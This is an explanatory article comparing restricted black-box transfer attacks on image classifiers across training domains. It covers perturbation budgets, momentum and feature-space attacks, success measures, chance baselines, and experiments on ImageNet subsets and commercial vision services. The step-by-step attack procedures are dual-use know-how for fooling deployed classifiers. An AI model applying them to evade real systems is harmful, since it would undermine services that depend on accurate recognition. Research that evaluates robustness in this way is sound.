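# Restricted black-box attacks on image classifiers and the loss of success across domains

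## What the attacker knows and how the loss is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as dog, lighthouse or spider. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can make these networks return the wrong class. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. A perturbation computed on one network often transfers, meaning that it also makes another network misclassify the picture, even if the two have different architectures. An attacker can therefore attack a model without access to its internals.

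A restricted black-box attack relies on transfer alone. The attacker cannot see inside the target model (the model under attack), query it while building the attack, or obtain its training data. They compute the perturbation on a source model of their own and apply it unchanged to the target. Most published tests of transfer use two models that learned from the same collection of images, which favors the attacker. Researchers disagree about how much of an attack's success remains when the models come from different domains, meaning they learned from different kinds of images or sort them into different classes. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some comes from loosely defined terms and inconsistent measurement.

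### The attack and its two goals

Write x for the clean image, y for its true class, f for the target model and δ for the perturbation. The perturbation budget ε caps the change to any single pixel value:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Pixel values run from 0 to 255. A budget of 16 on that scale is common in work on transfer, and Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, adopt it for that reason. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the target model gives a class t that the attacker chose beforehand:

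untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ y

targeted: f(x + δ) = t, where t ≠ y

In *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) define both goals this way and point out the tacit assumption that the picture still shows the same thing after the attack. That assumption is plausible for a photograph of a dog at a budget of 16, but it would fail at a budget large enough to obscure the dog with noise.

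The attacker computes δ on the source model, here s. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, set out the standard procedure. It uses a penalty L (the "loss function" of the literature), which is small when the model's scores fit the true class and large when they do not. At each step the attacker works out which way every pixel value must move to raise the penalty, moves it by a small fixed amount α, and cuts back whatever has strayed beyond the budget:

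δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of L(s(x + δ), y)))

For a targeted attack, the steps lower the penalty for class t instead. This procedure is an output-layer attack because it works on the source model's final class scores. A feature-space attack alters the source model's intermediate representations, and a generator attack trains another network to produce the perturbation for any image in one pass.

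The procedure does not use f. The perturbation transfers only to the extent that the two models respond similarly to the same change in pixels, and the similarity required depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack can move the image anywhere outside the region that f assigns to y, while a targeted attack must move it into the region that f assigns to t. A targeted attack also needs a class to aim at in the source model. If that model has no class t, the attacker must find one of its other classes to use as a stand-in, called a proxy class.

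### Levels of knowledge

A white-box attacker has the target model's parameters and can run the procedure above directly on f. Black-box attackers lack the parameters, but they differ considerably in what else they have.

| Attacker | Sees inside the target | Queries the target | Has data like the target's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes |
| Query access | no | yes | sometimes |
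| No-box | no | no | yes |
| Restricted black-box | no | no | no |

Suya and colleagues classified 164 attacks published between 2014 and 2023 by the attacker's access to the target and to data. They recorded whether the attacker may query the target before sending the final image, and whether a query returns only the predicted class, the scores of the few highest classes, or the scores of all classes. They also recorded whether the attacker's own data overlap completely, partially or not at all with the target's, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a decent model.

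Pretrained models complicate this scheme because an attacker who downloads a public classifier can benefit from its training images without owning any images. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attack by the data used to train the downloaded model. The same approach suits the restricted setting, where it matters whether the source model was trained on data like the target's, regardless of whether the attacker has a copy.

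Research covers the resulting grid very unevenly. Among attacks without queries, complete overlap is by far the most studied case. Attacks with no overlap appeared only recently, and Suya and colleagues know of just one that works without a pretrained model. They found none that assumes plentiful data that is only roughly similar to the target's training data, although they consider this a real attacker's most likely situation, since anyone can collect many such images from the internet. There is therefore much less evidence on restricted attacks than the size of the transfer literature suggests.

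The no-box setting is the one most similar to the restricted setting, and the two are easy to confuse. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) formally defined the no-box setting in *Adversarial Example Games*. The attacker may not query the target but knows a family F of classifiers that includes it, for instance all networks of a certain architecture. The attacker also has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data and can train a representative classifier from F.

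Bose and colleagues treat the attack as a game between two networks. A generator g turns an image x of class y, together with a random seed z, into an adversarial example within the budget. A classifier f from F labels the result. Training pushes the generator towards a higher penalty and the classifier towards a lower one:

max over g, min over f in F, of the average of L(f(g(x, y, z)), y)

Max and min can provably change places if the penalty, the distance measure and the family F are all convex and the generator can be any function that stays within the budget. The game then has an equilibrium, and the equilibrium generator is the best possible attack on the classifier in F that is hardest to fool. For linear classifiers with two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, the best generator returns x − y · ε · sign(w), where w holds the classifier's weights. This moves the averages of the two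 classes towards the boundary between them.

Neural networks of a fixed architecture do not satisfy the convexity condition, so for them the theorem is only a guide. Bose and colleagues add a term that rewards the classifier for accuracy on the reference dataset, and they found that the most effective attacks need it. The theory also assumes that the target's classes are known, that every classifier in F chooses from them, and that the generator trains on labelled examples of the kind it will attack. It does not cover an attacker who has neither the list of classes nor such examples.

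Other papers use "no-box" differently. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker has neither the target's training data nor its outputs, only some images that the target very probably classifies correctly. The attacker trains source models on these few images and attacks only the shallow layers, which extract low-level features and need little data to learn. The paper reports that with one image per class, the success rate is only about 3% below that of attacks with the complete training data. The images still belong to the target's own classes, so this result shows the effect of scarce data rather than foreign data.

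"Restricted black-box" has no fixed meaning either. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Against DeepFake Face Swapping*, use it for an attack that never queries the target. The attack is meant to protect people by perturbing their photographs so that face-swapping software makes poor forgeries from them. The software has no classes to confuse, so Dong, Wang and colleagues measure success by how badly the swapped face comes out. Their source model reconstructs faces and was trained on a separate set of pictures, though both models work with faces. They credit the term to a 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues, but Suya and colleagues list that paper among the query-based attacks.

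Inkawhich and colleagues (2020) call a black-box attack "strict" when the two models differ, to varying degrees, in training data or in classes. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) remove all overlap between the lists of classes. Their attack is restricted in its use of data but only nearly so in its use of queries, because it begins by running a limited number of ordinary images through the target and noting the predicted class of each, in order to find good proxy classes. The attacker does this only once and sends the target no adversarial images in this step. An attacker with no query access could not do it, though Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues think that an attentive one could guess many of the matches.

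### What "different domain" can mean

The term "cross-domain" covers three different changes, and a paper may make any one of them without the others. Suppose the target model sorts photographs of birds into species, and the attacker's source model is a classifier of everyday objects. The attacker might train a generator attack on satellite pictures, which changes the domain of the images used to build the attack but not the source model. They might instead use a source model trained on drawings of the same bird species, which changes the source model's training data but not the classes. Or they might use a source model that sorts photographs of birds by habitat, which changes the label space, the set of classes a model can output.

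The 2020 experiments by Inkawhich and colleagues show that two models can overlap in training data and in label space to very different degrees. They built two sets of 15 broad classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ten of the broad classes appear in both sets, but with different contents. "Bird" in one set consists of bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies; in the other it consists of house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels. Models trained on the two sets therefore share most of their labels but no training images. In another pairing, the source model learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the target learned 15 broad classes made from part of the same photographs. The source's training data included all of the target's, but their lists of classes barely resemble each other. In later experiments on disjoint ImageNet subsets,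 the models share neither training images nor labels.

In each of these designs, all the images are ImageNet photographs, alike in style and origin. Inkawhich and colleagues accurately call the tests "cross-distribution", but the shift is much smaller than one from holiday photographs to X-rays. These tests measure the effect of differences in classes and subject matter, but not the effect of changing the whole look of the images.

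The scheme of Suya and colleagues does not fully separate these cases. They define overlap over distributions, so two halves of one collection count as complete overlap even if they share no pictures. Partial overlap covers a match in either images or labels. One cell of their grid can therefore include both a pair of models with the same classes but different pictures and a pair with the same pictures but different classes, and there is no reason to expect these to be equally hard for an attacker.

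### How unequal comparisons mislead

To measure how much success an attack loses when the domain changes, everything else must stay the same. Suya and colleagues tested how much this matters in published rankings. In one case, they examined a comparison between the Square Attack, which uses only queries, and a newer method by Tashiro and colleagues, which combines queries with four source models. In a rerun of that experiment, the Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries, while the newer method succeeded on 97.7% with an average of 1,242. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same four source models, trying plain transfer first and using queries only on images where transfer failed. This combination succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, less than a tenth of the newer method's count. The newer method's apparent advantage had come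 from its access to the source models.

Suya and colleagues found a similar problem with running time when they ran a range of targeted attacks for 100 steps, and then again for 30 minutes per batch of images. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, by convention ten for untargeted attacks, and 40 in one of the few papers that test targeted ones. Most of the targeted attacks kept improving past step 40, and the success rate of one, MIDI-FGSM, rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. MIDI-FGSM ranked slightly below SMI-FGSM at equal step counts but above it at equal running time, because each of its steps takes about half as long.

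The attacker also cannot tell from the source model when to stop. Success on the source model reached 100% almost at once, long before success on the target had levelled off. Against a target hardened by training on adversarial examples, success peaked at around ten steps while the penalty on the source model kept rising. A restricted attacker cannot query the target to check, and so has to guess when to stop.

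Inkawhich and colleagues stop their attacks at ten steps in both papers, although the attacks are targeted. They use the same limit for in-domain results (source and target models trained on the same domain) and cross-domain results, so the two are comparable. However, neither result is necessarily the most the attack could achieve, and longer runs might not raise both by the same factor.

### Measures of success

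Published papers use "success" to mean at least four different quantities, and the choice of quantity can change the reported result for the same attack by ten points or more.

The error rate is the share of attacked images that the target model misclassifies, counting only images that it classified correctly before the attack. The fooling rate is the share of all attacked images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. For example, suppose the target model classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack. The attack makes it misclassify 350 of those 700 and changes the predicted class of 250 of the other 300. The error rate is then 350 out of 700, or 50%, and the fooling rate is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

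Papers define "fooling rate" differently, so the term needs checking in each one. Gu and colleagues give it two further meanings. Their glossary defines it as the share of images that the target misclassifies. Their evaluation section defines it as Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source model and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. The second definition makes little sense when the two models have different label sets. A source model with no lighthouse class misclassifies every lighthouse image before the attack, so P includes all of them and Q/P no longer isolates transfer.

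Sun and colleagues report a different measure, the target model's remaining accuracy. Averaged over seven ImageNet models, it falls from 67.0% on clean images to 26.2% under one of their shallow-layer attacks. The attack therefore fooled the models on about 61% of the images they had classified correctly, assuming that it did not turn any wrong answers into right ones. The error rate under attack is higher, about 74%, because the models had already misclassified a third of the images.

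For targeted attacks, the measure is the targeted success rate, the share of attacked images that the target model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. This rate cannot exceed the error rate on the same images, because assigning an image to the chosen class is also an error. If the error rate is high but the targeted success rate is low, the perturbation causes errors, but usually not the one the attacker wants.

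The cost of changing domain then has a natural expression, the retained share:

retained share = cross-domain success ÷ in-domain success

Both figures must come from the same attack, run with the same budget on the same images against the same target model. Only the source model may differ, ideally only in its training data. Inkawhich and colleagues came close to this design in their 2020 experiments. They attacked the same target network from two source networks of identical architecture, one trained on the target's set of classes and the other on the alternative set.

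Comparing error rates from papers that used different attacks and targets can misstate the loss across domains. Suppose one paper reports an in-domain error rate of 80% and another reports a cross-domain error rate of 30%, but the second used a weaker attack and a more robust target. With an in-domain source, that weaker attack would have reached only 40% against the same target. Random noise at the same budget would make this target err on 20% of the images.

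| Comparison | In-domain | Cross-domain | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different attacks and targets | 80% | 30% | 38% |
| Same attack and target | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Same attack and target, noise subtracted | 20% | 10% | 50% |

The careless comparison attributes a loss of more than three fifths to the change of domain, although three quarters of the success survived. The last row corrects in the other direction, by lowering the retained share. If noise that contains no information about any model already causes errors on 20% of the images, those errors are not evidence of transfer, and they inflate the retained share because both figures include them in full. Subtracting them is a rough correction, since the attack itself might have caused errors on some of the same images. Ignoring noise is worse, particularly at large budgets and against fragile targets. The main tables of transfer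 results in both papers by Inkawhich and colleagues compare attacks only with one another, not with random noise.

A ceiling on success rates can also hide the loss. Suya and colleagues note that nearly all attacks approach 100% success against ordinary models when the budget is large, and that differences appear only in harder tests, with a smaller budget, a hardened target or a targeted goal. If the in-domain attack reaches 99% and the cross-domain attack 97%, the retained share is close to one, but the domain may still matter, because halving the budget might lower the figures to 60% and 30%.

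For targeted attacks there is a further baseline, the number of hits that come about by luck. Suppose a perturbation makes the target model err but carries no information about the attacker's chosen class. If the target has K classes and the attacker picks t at random from the K − 1 wrong ones, then

chance hits = error rate ÷ (K − 1)

The disjoint ImageNet subsets have 15 classes, so an error rate of 70% gives a targeted success rate of 70 ÷ 14, or 5%, by chance. With 1,000 classes and the same error rate, chance gives about 0.07%. A targeted success rate of 5% is therefore no better than chance with 15 classes, but about 70 times the chance level with 1,000.

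The formula holds if the attacker picks the target class t at random, even when the errors are concentrated in a few classes, because picks that land on those classes balance picks that miss them. It fails if the attacker chooses t deliberately. For example, if the target model tends to misclassify perturbed animals as "lizard", an attacker who aims at "lizard" will succeed more often than the formula predicts. The right baseline is then the rate at which an untargeted attack on the same images causes them to be classified as t.

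### Two views of the loss

On one view, the change of domain is a real barrier. Attacks transfer because two models trained on similar data learn similar things, so tests on a shared dataset have overstated how well attacks work. Inkawhich and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such tests have probably led to "overly optimistic estimates of transferability", and Suya and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that removing the overlap in data can significantly undermine an attack. On the other view, adversarial patterns depend largely on properties of images and networks in general and only partly on a particular dataset. Networks trained on different pictures still come to rely on many of the same textures and shapes, so a perturbation that disrupts these should work widely, as it did for a generator attack that Naseer and colleagues published in 2019 and aimed at models with entirely different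 classes. People who hold this view tend to attribute a poor cross-domain result to an attack that was fitted too closely to the source model's class boundaries. The two views overlap, since the 2021 paper that warns of optimistic estimates also bases its method on shared features, and hardly anyone claims that attacks keep none of their success in a new domain or that they always keep all of it. The disagreement is over how much they keep in a fair comparison, whether this holds for targeted attacks as well as untargeted ones, and whether better attacks can close the gap.

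## The case that a change of domain is a real barrier

Most published tests of transfer train the attacker's model and the target on the same images. Inkawhich and colleagues (2020) point out that this assumes the attacker can either find a public model trained on the target's dataset or train one on that dataset themselves. Many companies withhold their training data for commercial, security or privacy reasons, so an outsider often can't do either. The published success rates may therefore overstate how well such an attacker would do.

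*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which Katzir and Elovici found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would transfer to an unseen target. A restricted attacker cannot check beforehand whether an example will work, so the average success rate is their best guide, and a fall in that rate worsens their odds on every attempt.

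To test the barrier view, Inkawhich and colleagues put two very different kinds of attack through the nearly matched comparison described earlier.

### What the two attacks optimise

TMIM is the targeted form of a momentum method that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues published in 2018. It is an output-layer attack and follows the step-by-step procedure given earlier, except that each step follows an accumulated direction instead of the latest gradient alone:

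G = gradient of L(s(x + δ), t)

m ← μ · m + G ÷ ‖G‖₁

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(m))

The penalty L is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the source model gives to the chosen class t. It falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. Dividing each gradient by ‖G‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, puts all the gradients on one scale, and μ sets how much of the earlier directions carries over. Momentum keeps the attack from following small irregularities in the source model, but the penalty still depends only on that model's final scores.

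The feature distribution attack (FDA) is a feature-space attack. The attacker first trains small helper networks on the source model's intermediate representations, leaving the source model itself unchanged. Each helper reads the representation at one layer ℓ, written s_ℓ(x), and estimates the probability p that it came from an image of one particular class. In its fullest form the attack looks for the δ that maximises

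average over layers ℓ of [ p(t | s_ℓ(x + δ)) + η · ‖s_ℓ(x + δ) − s_ℓ(x)‖ ÷ ‖s_ℓ(x)‖ ] − γ · L(s(x + δ), t)

The term p(t | s_ℓ(x + δ)) is high when the perturbed image looks like class t at layer ℓ. The η term grows with the distance from the clean image's representation, relative to that representation's length. The γ term is TMIM's own penalty, which also pushes the source model toward outputting t. Inkawhich and colleagues set η to 0.00001 and γ to 0.001 for the tests with separate datasets. Resemblance to class t therefore dominates, because p can range from 0 to 1, while moving the representation by its full original length would add only 0.00001 to the total.

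The number in the attack's name is the number of layers it uses, and "+xent" means that it includes the cross-entropy term. FDA(1) is the older single-layer attack, and FDA(5)+xent uses five layers and the final output. To choose the layers, Inkawhich and colleagues ran trial attacks, kept the best single layer, and then repeatedly added the layer that helped most when combined with those already chosen. A restricted attacker could do the same with two models of their own.

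Both attacks use the momentum update, a budget of 16, a step size of 2 and at most ten steps, so they differ only in what they optimise. The choice of objective makes a large difference even without a change of domain. Inkawhich and colleagues used a ResNet-50 network to attack a DenseNet-121 network, both trained on all of ImageNet. TMIM achieved a targeted success rate of 3.0% and FDA(5)+xent achieved 57.9%.

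### Ten shared classes and no shared photographs

The cross-domain tests use three subsets of ImageNet, called Restricted-ImageNet A, B and C. Sets A and B are the two sets of 15 broad classes described earlier. They have no photographs in common but share ten class names: fish, bird, lizard, snake, spider, dog, cat, insect, boat and car-truck. Set A adds turtle, big game, glassware, train and fungus, while set B adds crab, small game, musical instrument, computer and fruit. The tests use set C, which has 20 broad classes, only as a larger source domain for attacks on a target trained on all of ImageNet.

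Inkawhich and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on each set. The accuracy of these models on clean images gives some idea of how different A and B are. On the shared classes, the four models trained on A or B scored between 93% and 97% on photographs from their own set and between 81% and 88% on those from the other set. Accuracy therefore fell by 8 to 14 points when the photographs changed, even without an attack.

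The attacks used the ResNet-50 as the source and the DenseNet-121 as the target. Inkawhich and colleagues took validation images from the ten shared classes, kept those that both models classified correctly, and aimed each at the other nine shared classes in turn. This attacker knows most of the target's class list, which makes the test easier than the fully restricted setting. A later section covers the harder problem of disjoint class lists.

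### The same target attacked from two sources

Against the DenseNet-121 trained on set B, TMIM's targeted success rate was 21.4% when the source model was also trained on set B and 11.7% when the source was trained on set A. The rate for FDA(5)+xent fell from 78.5% to 63.1%. The table gives the results for both targets. Each pair of figures shows the error rate followed by the targeted success rate, and the retained shares are for targeted success.

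| Target | Attack | In-domain source | Cross-domain source | Retained share | Retained share, chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | TMIM | 33.5% / 21.4% | 37.8% / 11.7% | 55% | 42% |
| B | FDA(1) | 70.9% / 60.8% | 67.7% / 45.8% | 75% | 72% |
| B | FDA(5)+xent | 81.8% / 78.5% | 77.0% / 63.1% | 80% | 79% |
| A | TMIM | 29.9% / 19.2% | 34.8% / 11.4% | 59% | 47% |
| A | FDA(1) | 66.0% / 57.3% | 67.0% / 40.8% | 71% | 67% |
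| A | FDA(5)+xent | 80.9% / 77.8% | 74.4% / 56.2% | 72% | 70% |

The attacker here aims only at the nine other shared classes, so a perturbation with no information about the chosen class would hit it, on average, at no more than one ninth of the error rate, compared with the one fourteenth given by the earlier chance formula. It would reach this limit if all the target's errors fell within those nine classes. Against target B, the limit is 3.7% for TMIM with an in-domain source and 4.2% with a cross-domain source. For FDA(5)+xent, the limits are 9.1% and 8.6%. TMIM's cross-domain figure of 11.7% is nearly three times its limit, but chance could account for a larger share of it than of the in-domain figure, so the retained share is lower after correcting for chance.

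These results support the view that a change of domain is a real barrier to targeted attacks. Such attacks transfer clearly worse between two models that share no training photographs, even when the architectures, the ten classes and the photograph collection are the same. The standard output-layer attack loses about two fifths of its targeted success, or more than half after subtracting the success expected by chance.

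The error rates support the barrier view much less strongly. TMIM's error rate is higher with the cross-domain source, by 4.3 points on target B and 4.9 on target A. The perturbations still cause errors, but a smaller share of those errors are the class the attacker chose. Against target B, that share was 64% for TMIM with an in-domain source and 31% with a cross-domain source. For FDA(5)+xent the shares were 96% and 82%. However, all of these attacks were targeted, so their error rates are a by-product, and an attack designed to cause any error might lose more or less.

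The comparison is also not perfectly matched, because the attacked images come from the source model's own validation set and so change with the source. When the source was trained on set A, the target trained on set B receives pictures of bramblings and jays, which were not in its training data. The target classified these pictures correctly before the attack, but perhaps by a narrower margin, which could explain why TMIM causes more errors with the foreign source. If so, the comparison understates how much success attacks lose across domains.

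Inkawhich and colleagues applied the perturbations from each source to both targets, so the same data allow a second comparison in which the images are nearly constant. With the source trained on A, FDA(5)+xent reached 77.8% targeted success on target A and 63.1% on target B, a ratio of 81%. With the source trained on B, it reached 78.5% on target B and 56.2% on target A, a ratio of 72%. For TMIM, the ratios are 61% and 53%. The two targets are about equally vulnerable to sources from their own domain, so the change of target probably explains little of the drop. Across both comparisons, FDA(5)+xent loses 19% to 28% of its targeted success, and TMIM loses 39% to 47%. In both, the cross-domain images are still unfamiliar to the target, and removing that problem would require attacking one set of images from both sources.

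The choice of layers may also have affected the results for target A. Inkawhich and colleagues chose the five layers by running attacks from the ResNet-50 trained on A against the DenseNet-121 trained on A, so the in-domain figure for target A benefits from tuning against the model under attack. FDA(5)+xent retains less on target A than on target B, while TMIM, which has no layers to choose, retains slightly more. This is consistent with tuning having raised the in-domain figure for target A, but two targets are too few to confirm it.

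### When one model has many more classes

In the other two scenarios, one model learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other learned only a few broad ones. The table repeats target B's results for comparison, again with the error rate before the targeted success rate.

| Source domain → target domain | TMIM | FDA(5) | FDA(5)+xent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → B | 33.5% / 21.4% | 79.7% / 75.4% | 81.8% / 78.5% |
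| A → B | 37.8% / 11.7% | 76.5% / 61.9% | 77.0% / 63.1% |
| Full ImageNet → B | 16.4% / 3.3% | 59.2% / 45.5% | 48.8% / 36.3% |
| Full ImageNet → full ImageNet | 44.7% / 3.0% | 94.2% / 38.6% | 90.9% / 57.9% |
| A → full ImageNet | 29.2% / 0.9% | 58.8% / 12.2% | 59.3% / 12.6% |
| B → full ImageNet | 32.0% / 1.0% | 60.7% / 11.7% | 61.3% / 12.2% |
| C → full ImageNet | 35.3% / 2.7% | 80.5% / 22.4% | 81.1% / 23.9% |

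Target B's training photographs are all in ImageNet, yet a source model trained on the whole of ImageNet produced weaker attacks on B than the source trained on A, whose training data included none of those photographs. TMIM's targeted success was 3.3%, about 15% of its in-domain figure, while FDA(5) kept about 60% of its own. The results against target A were nearly the same, at 2.7% for TMIM and 45.5% for FDA(5). Having the target's photographs was therefore not enough when the source model sorted them into different classes. This extends the case for a barrier beyond the secrecy of training data, since the attacker would also need to know how the target's owner had labelled the images.

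Adding the cross-entropy term to FDA(5) lowered targeted success on target B from 45.5% to 36.3%, although the term helped in every other pairing. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two models' class boundaries differ too much for the source model's final scores to be a useful guide.

Some of the loss may come from the procedure. To aim at "bird", the attacker randomly picked one of the five bird species in the target model's class and used it as the target class in the source model. The attacker also had 14 classes to aim at instead of nine, and Inkawhich and colleagues reused the layers and weights from their full-ImageNet experiments without retuning them. Chance is a minor factor, because luck alone would give TMIM at most about 1.2% and FDA(5) about 4.2%.

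The reverse case, a small source domain and a full-ImageNet target, has the lowest success rates. From the source trained on A, FDA(5)+xent reached 12.6%, compared with 57.9% when both models learned all of ImageNet. Dividing one by the other gives a retained share of 22%, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing:

- In the in-domain test, the images came from all 1,000 classes, and each attack aimed at a single class picked at random. In the cross-domain test, the images came only from the classes that make up set A, and each attack aimed at one of 14 broad classes.
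- In the cross-domain test, the attack succeeded if the target model gave any of the three to five ImageNet classes that make up the chosen broad class. This is more lenient than requiring one exact class. It is also strict in its own way, since ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog and only five of them counted as "dog".
- Inkawhich and colleagues had selected the layers for the in-domain attack on this same pair of full-ImageNet models. For the cross-domain attack they reused the layers that had worked best from A to A.

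The 22% is therefore only a rough indication of a large loss. The ratio is even less informative for TMIM, because its in-domain targeted success was only 3.0%. Its 0.9% from the source trained on A is below 2.1%, the most that chance could produce at that error rate.

Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the source model's simpler task. A network that only has to tell birds from boats does not need to learn the details that separate one bird from another. The results for set C fit this explanation, because moving from 15 to 20 broad classes nearly doubled the targeted success of FDA(5)+xent. But set C's "dog" class consists of five kinds of retriever, while the dogs in set A range from basset to malamute, so the improvement may come partly from narrower classes and not only from a larger number of them.

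### Commercial vision services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, measured transfer against models whose training data really are secret. They ran nine attacks on their own source models and sent the resulting images to four commercial services, from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. In the object-recognition test, the source models learned ten ImageNet classes from about 500 photographs each, and some started from a public model trained on all of ImageNet. The budget was 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, large enough to leave faint visible noise, and Mao and colleagues call the experiment a stress test.

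Commercial services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels do not correspond to ImageNet's. Mao and colleagues therefore inspected the responses to clean images and listed by hand the labels they would accept for each of the ten classes. An image counts as misclassified if the service returns no accepted label for its true class with enough confidence. It counts as matched if the service returns an accepted label for the wrong class that the source model gave it. An image can be matched without being misclassified, since the response may include accepted labels for both classes.

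Averaged over all the attacks and settings in the main analysis, the misclassification rates ranged from 6.4% to 23.2% and the matching rates from 2.9% to 10.0%. Mao and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks perform poorly on average, although they advise the services to take them seriously because an attempt takes so few resources. They also warn against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on ten classes and the lists of accepted labels.

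The comparison with random noise weakens the case for transfer more. Mao and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full budget, and drew new noise until the result fooled the source model or they reached 1,000 attempts.

| Service | Average over attacks, misclassified | Random noise, misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
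| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The noise did more harm than the average attack on all four services. The comparison is partly unfair, because several attacks deliberately keep the perturbation small, while the noise always uses the whole budget. A single-step attack that also uses the whole budget is a better comparison. In the regression that Mao and colleagues fitted to their main results, such an attack makes Google's service misclassify about 30% of images, which is still fewer than the noise does. In a separate regression, the estimates for the best source architecture are about 5 to 12 points above the noise on the four services. At this budget, then, only a small part of the errors on commercial services appears to depend on information from a source model.

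The matching rates are also weak evidence that a targeted attack would work. Seven of the nine attacks were untargeted, and the "chosen" class was whatever the source model predicted afterwards. Mao and colleagues do not report how often noise or clean images match a wrong class by accident. Accidental matches are plausible because the accepted labels include broad ones, such as "sports" for baseball.

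In a second test, three of the services classified faces as male or female. The source and target models had the same two classes, so mismatched labels could not lower the success rate. The average share of faces whose classification changed was still only 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and the direction of the change.

The barrier view predicts rates like these, but they cannot show that the change of domain is the cause. Commercial models also differ from the source models in architecture, size and how they handle images, as well as in training data. Nobody outside these companies can train a source model on their data, so there is no in-domain success rate to compare these rates with. Attacks from an in-domain source might transfer almost as poorly.

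### Changing the source of the data

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, designed a test that separates some of these factors. They first tried to attack commercial services, but did not know what data to train the source model on. Their framework, DUMB, describes an attack by whether the source and target models differ in where their datasets came from, in architecture, and in class balance, meaning how many training images each class has. These three possible mismatches give eight cases, from a full match to a mismatch on all three.

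Alecci and colleagues built two datasets for each of three two-class tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), one from Google's image search and one from Bing's. They checked the pictures by hand, removed paintings and sketches, and kept 10,000 per dataset. Both models in a pair therefore have the same classes and the same kind of photographs, and only the search engine differs. From about 13,000 tests, they report that mismatches in data, balance and architecture cause a "non-negligible loss of attack performance". They also found that a difference in class balance can greatly hinder an attack, an effect that experiments on the ImageNet subsets leave largely untested.

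The Google and Bing datasets may overlap, because the two search engines probably return some of the same pictures, and Alecci and colleagues describe removing duplicates within each dataset but not between them. Any overlap would make the loss from a change of data look smaller than it is.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applies the same framework to detectors of faked faces. Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of videos and attacked them with images from that collection and from another. When the source and target were different detectors, the strongest of the three attacks succeeded on 89.8% of images from the training collection and 66.7% of images from the other. They call the second case "cross-dataset", but the source and target had learned from the same videos in both cases, so the drop of 23 points comes from the attacked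 images and not from the source model's training.

The deepfake study shows that changing the images alone can shift success by a large amount, which matters because Inkawhich and colleagues changed the images together with the source. The change lowered the success rate in the deepfake study, whereas unfamiliar images may have raised TMIM's error rate in the ImageNet test. Oddly, on images from the other collection, an attacker who used the target detector itself as the source did slightly worse than one who used a different detector, for all three attacks. If the deepfake figures mainly measured transfer, the first attacker should have done much better.

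### The reply that these are all ImageNet photographs

Sets A and B are close in subject as well as in style, because closely related classes often fall on opposite sides of the split. The dogs in set A are the basset, Walker hound, Staffordshire bull terrier, collie and malamute, and those in set B are the beagle, English foxhound, American Staffordshire terrier, Border collie and Siberian husky. A critic can fairly say that a model trained on one set has learned nearly everything needed to recognize the dogs in the other, so the test provides little evidence about a larger change of domain.

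Supporters of the barrier view can use this objection themselves. If replacing bassets with beagles already removes between a fifth and almost half of a targeted attack's success, a larger change should reduce it further, and the ImageNet results are then a lower limit on the loss. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the loss grows steadily with the difference between the domains. The source model trained on all of ImageNet shared every photograph with target B and still transferred worse than a model that shared none, which is a reason for caution. Domains can also differ in several ways at once, so there is no obvious single scale for how far apart they are. Only tests with truly different kinds of images can settle whether the loss keeps growing.

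The choice of target architecture made a much larger difference than the move from set A to set B. When both models were trained on all of ImageNet, FDA(5)+xent from a DenseNet-121 reached 77.1% targeted success on a larger DenseNet and 24.4% on MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. An outsider who knows the kind of images but not the architecture may therefore lack the more important information.

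Inkawhich and colleagues hypothesised that transfer would be harder without identical training data, and their results confirmed it, but they warn that a company may be "lulled into a false sense of security" by keeping its data secret. When the training sets shared ten classes but no photographs, their strongest attack still made the target give the chosen class more than half the time. TMIM succeeded only about 11% of the time, so a company that had tested its model only against TMIM might have concluded that secrecy was protecting it.

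## The case that adversarial patterns are shared across domains

In the ImageNet tests, the choice of attack mattered more than the change of domain. With the same foreign source model, FDA(5)+xent made the target output the chosen class about five times as often as TMIM did. People who believe that adversarial patterns are shared across domains generalise from results like this. If they are right that attacks fail mainly by fitting the source model too closely, a low success rate shows that the attack was poor and is little evidence of whether the target is safe.

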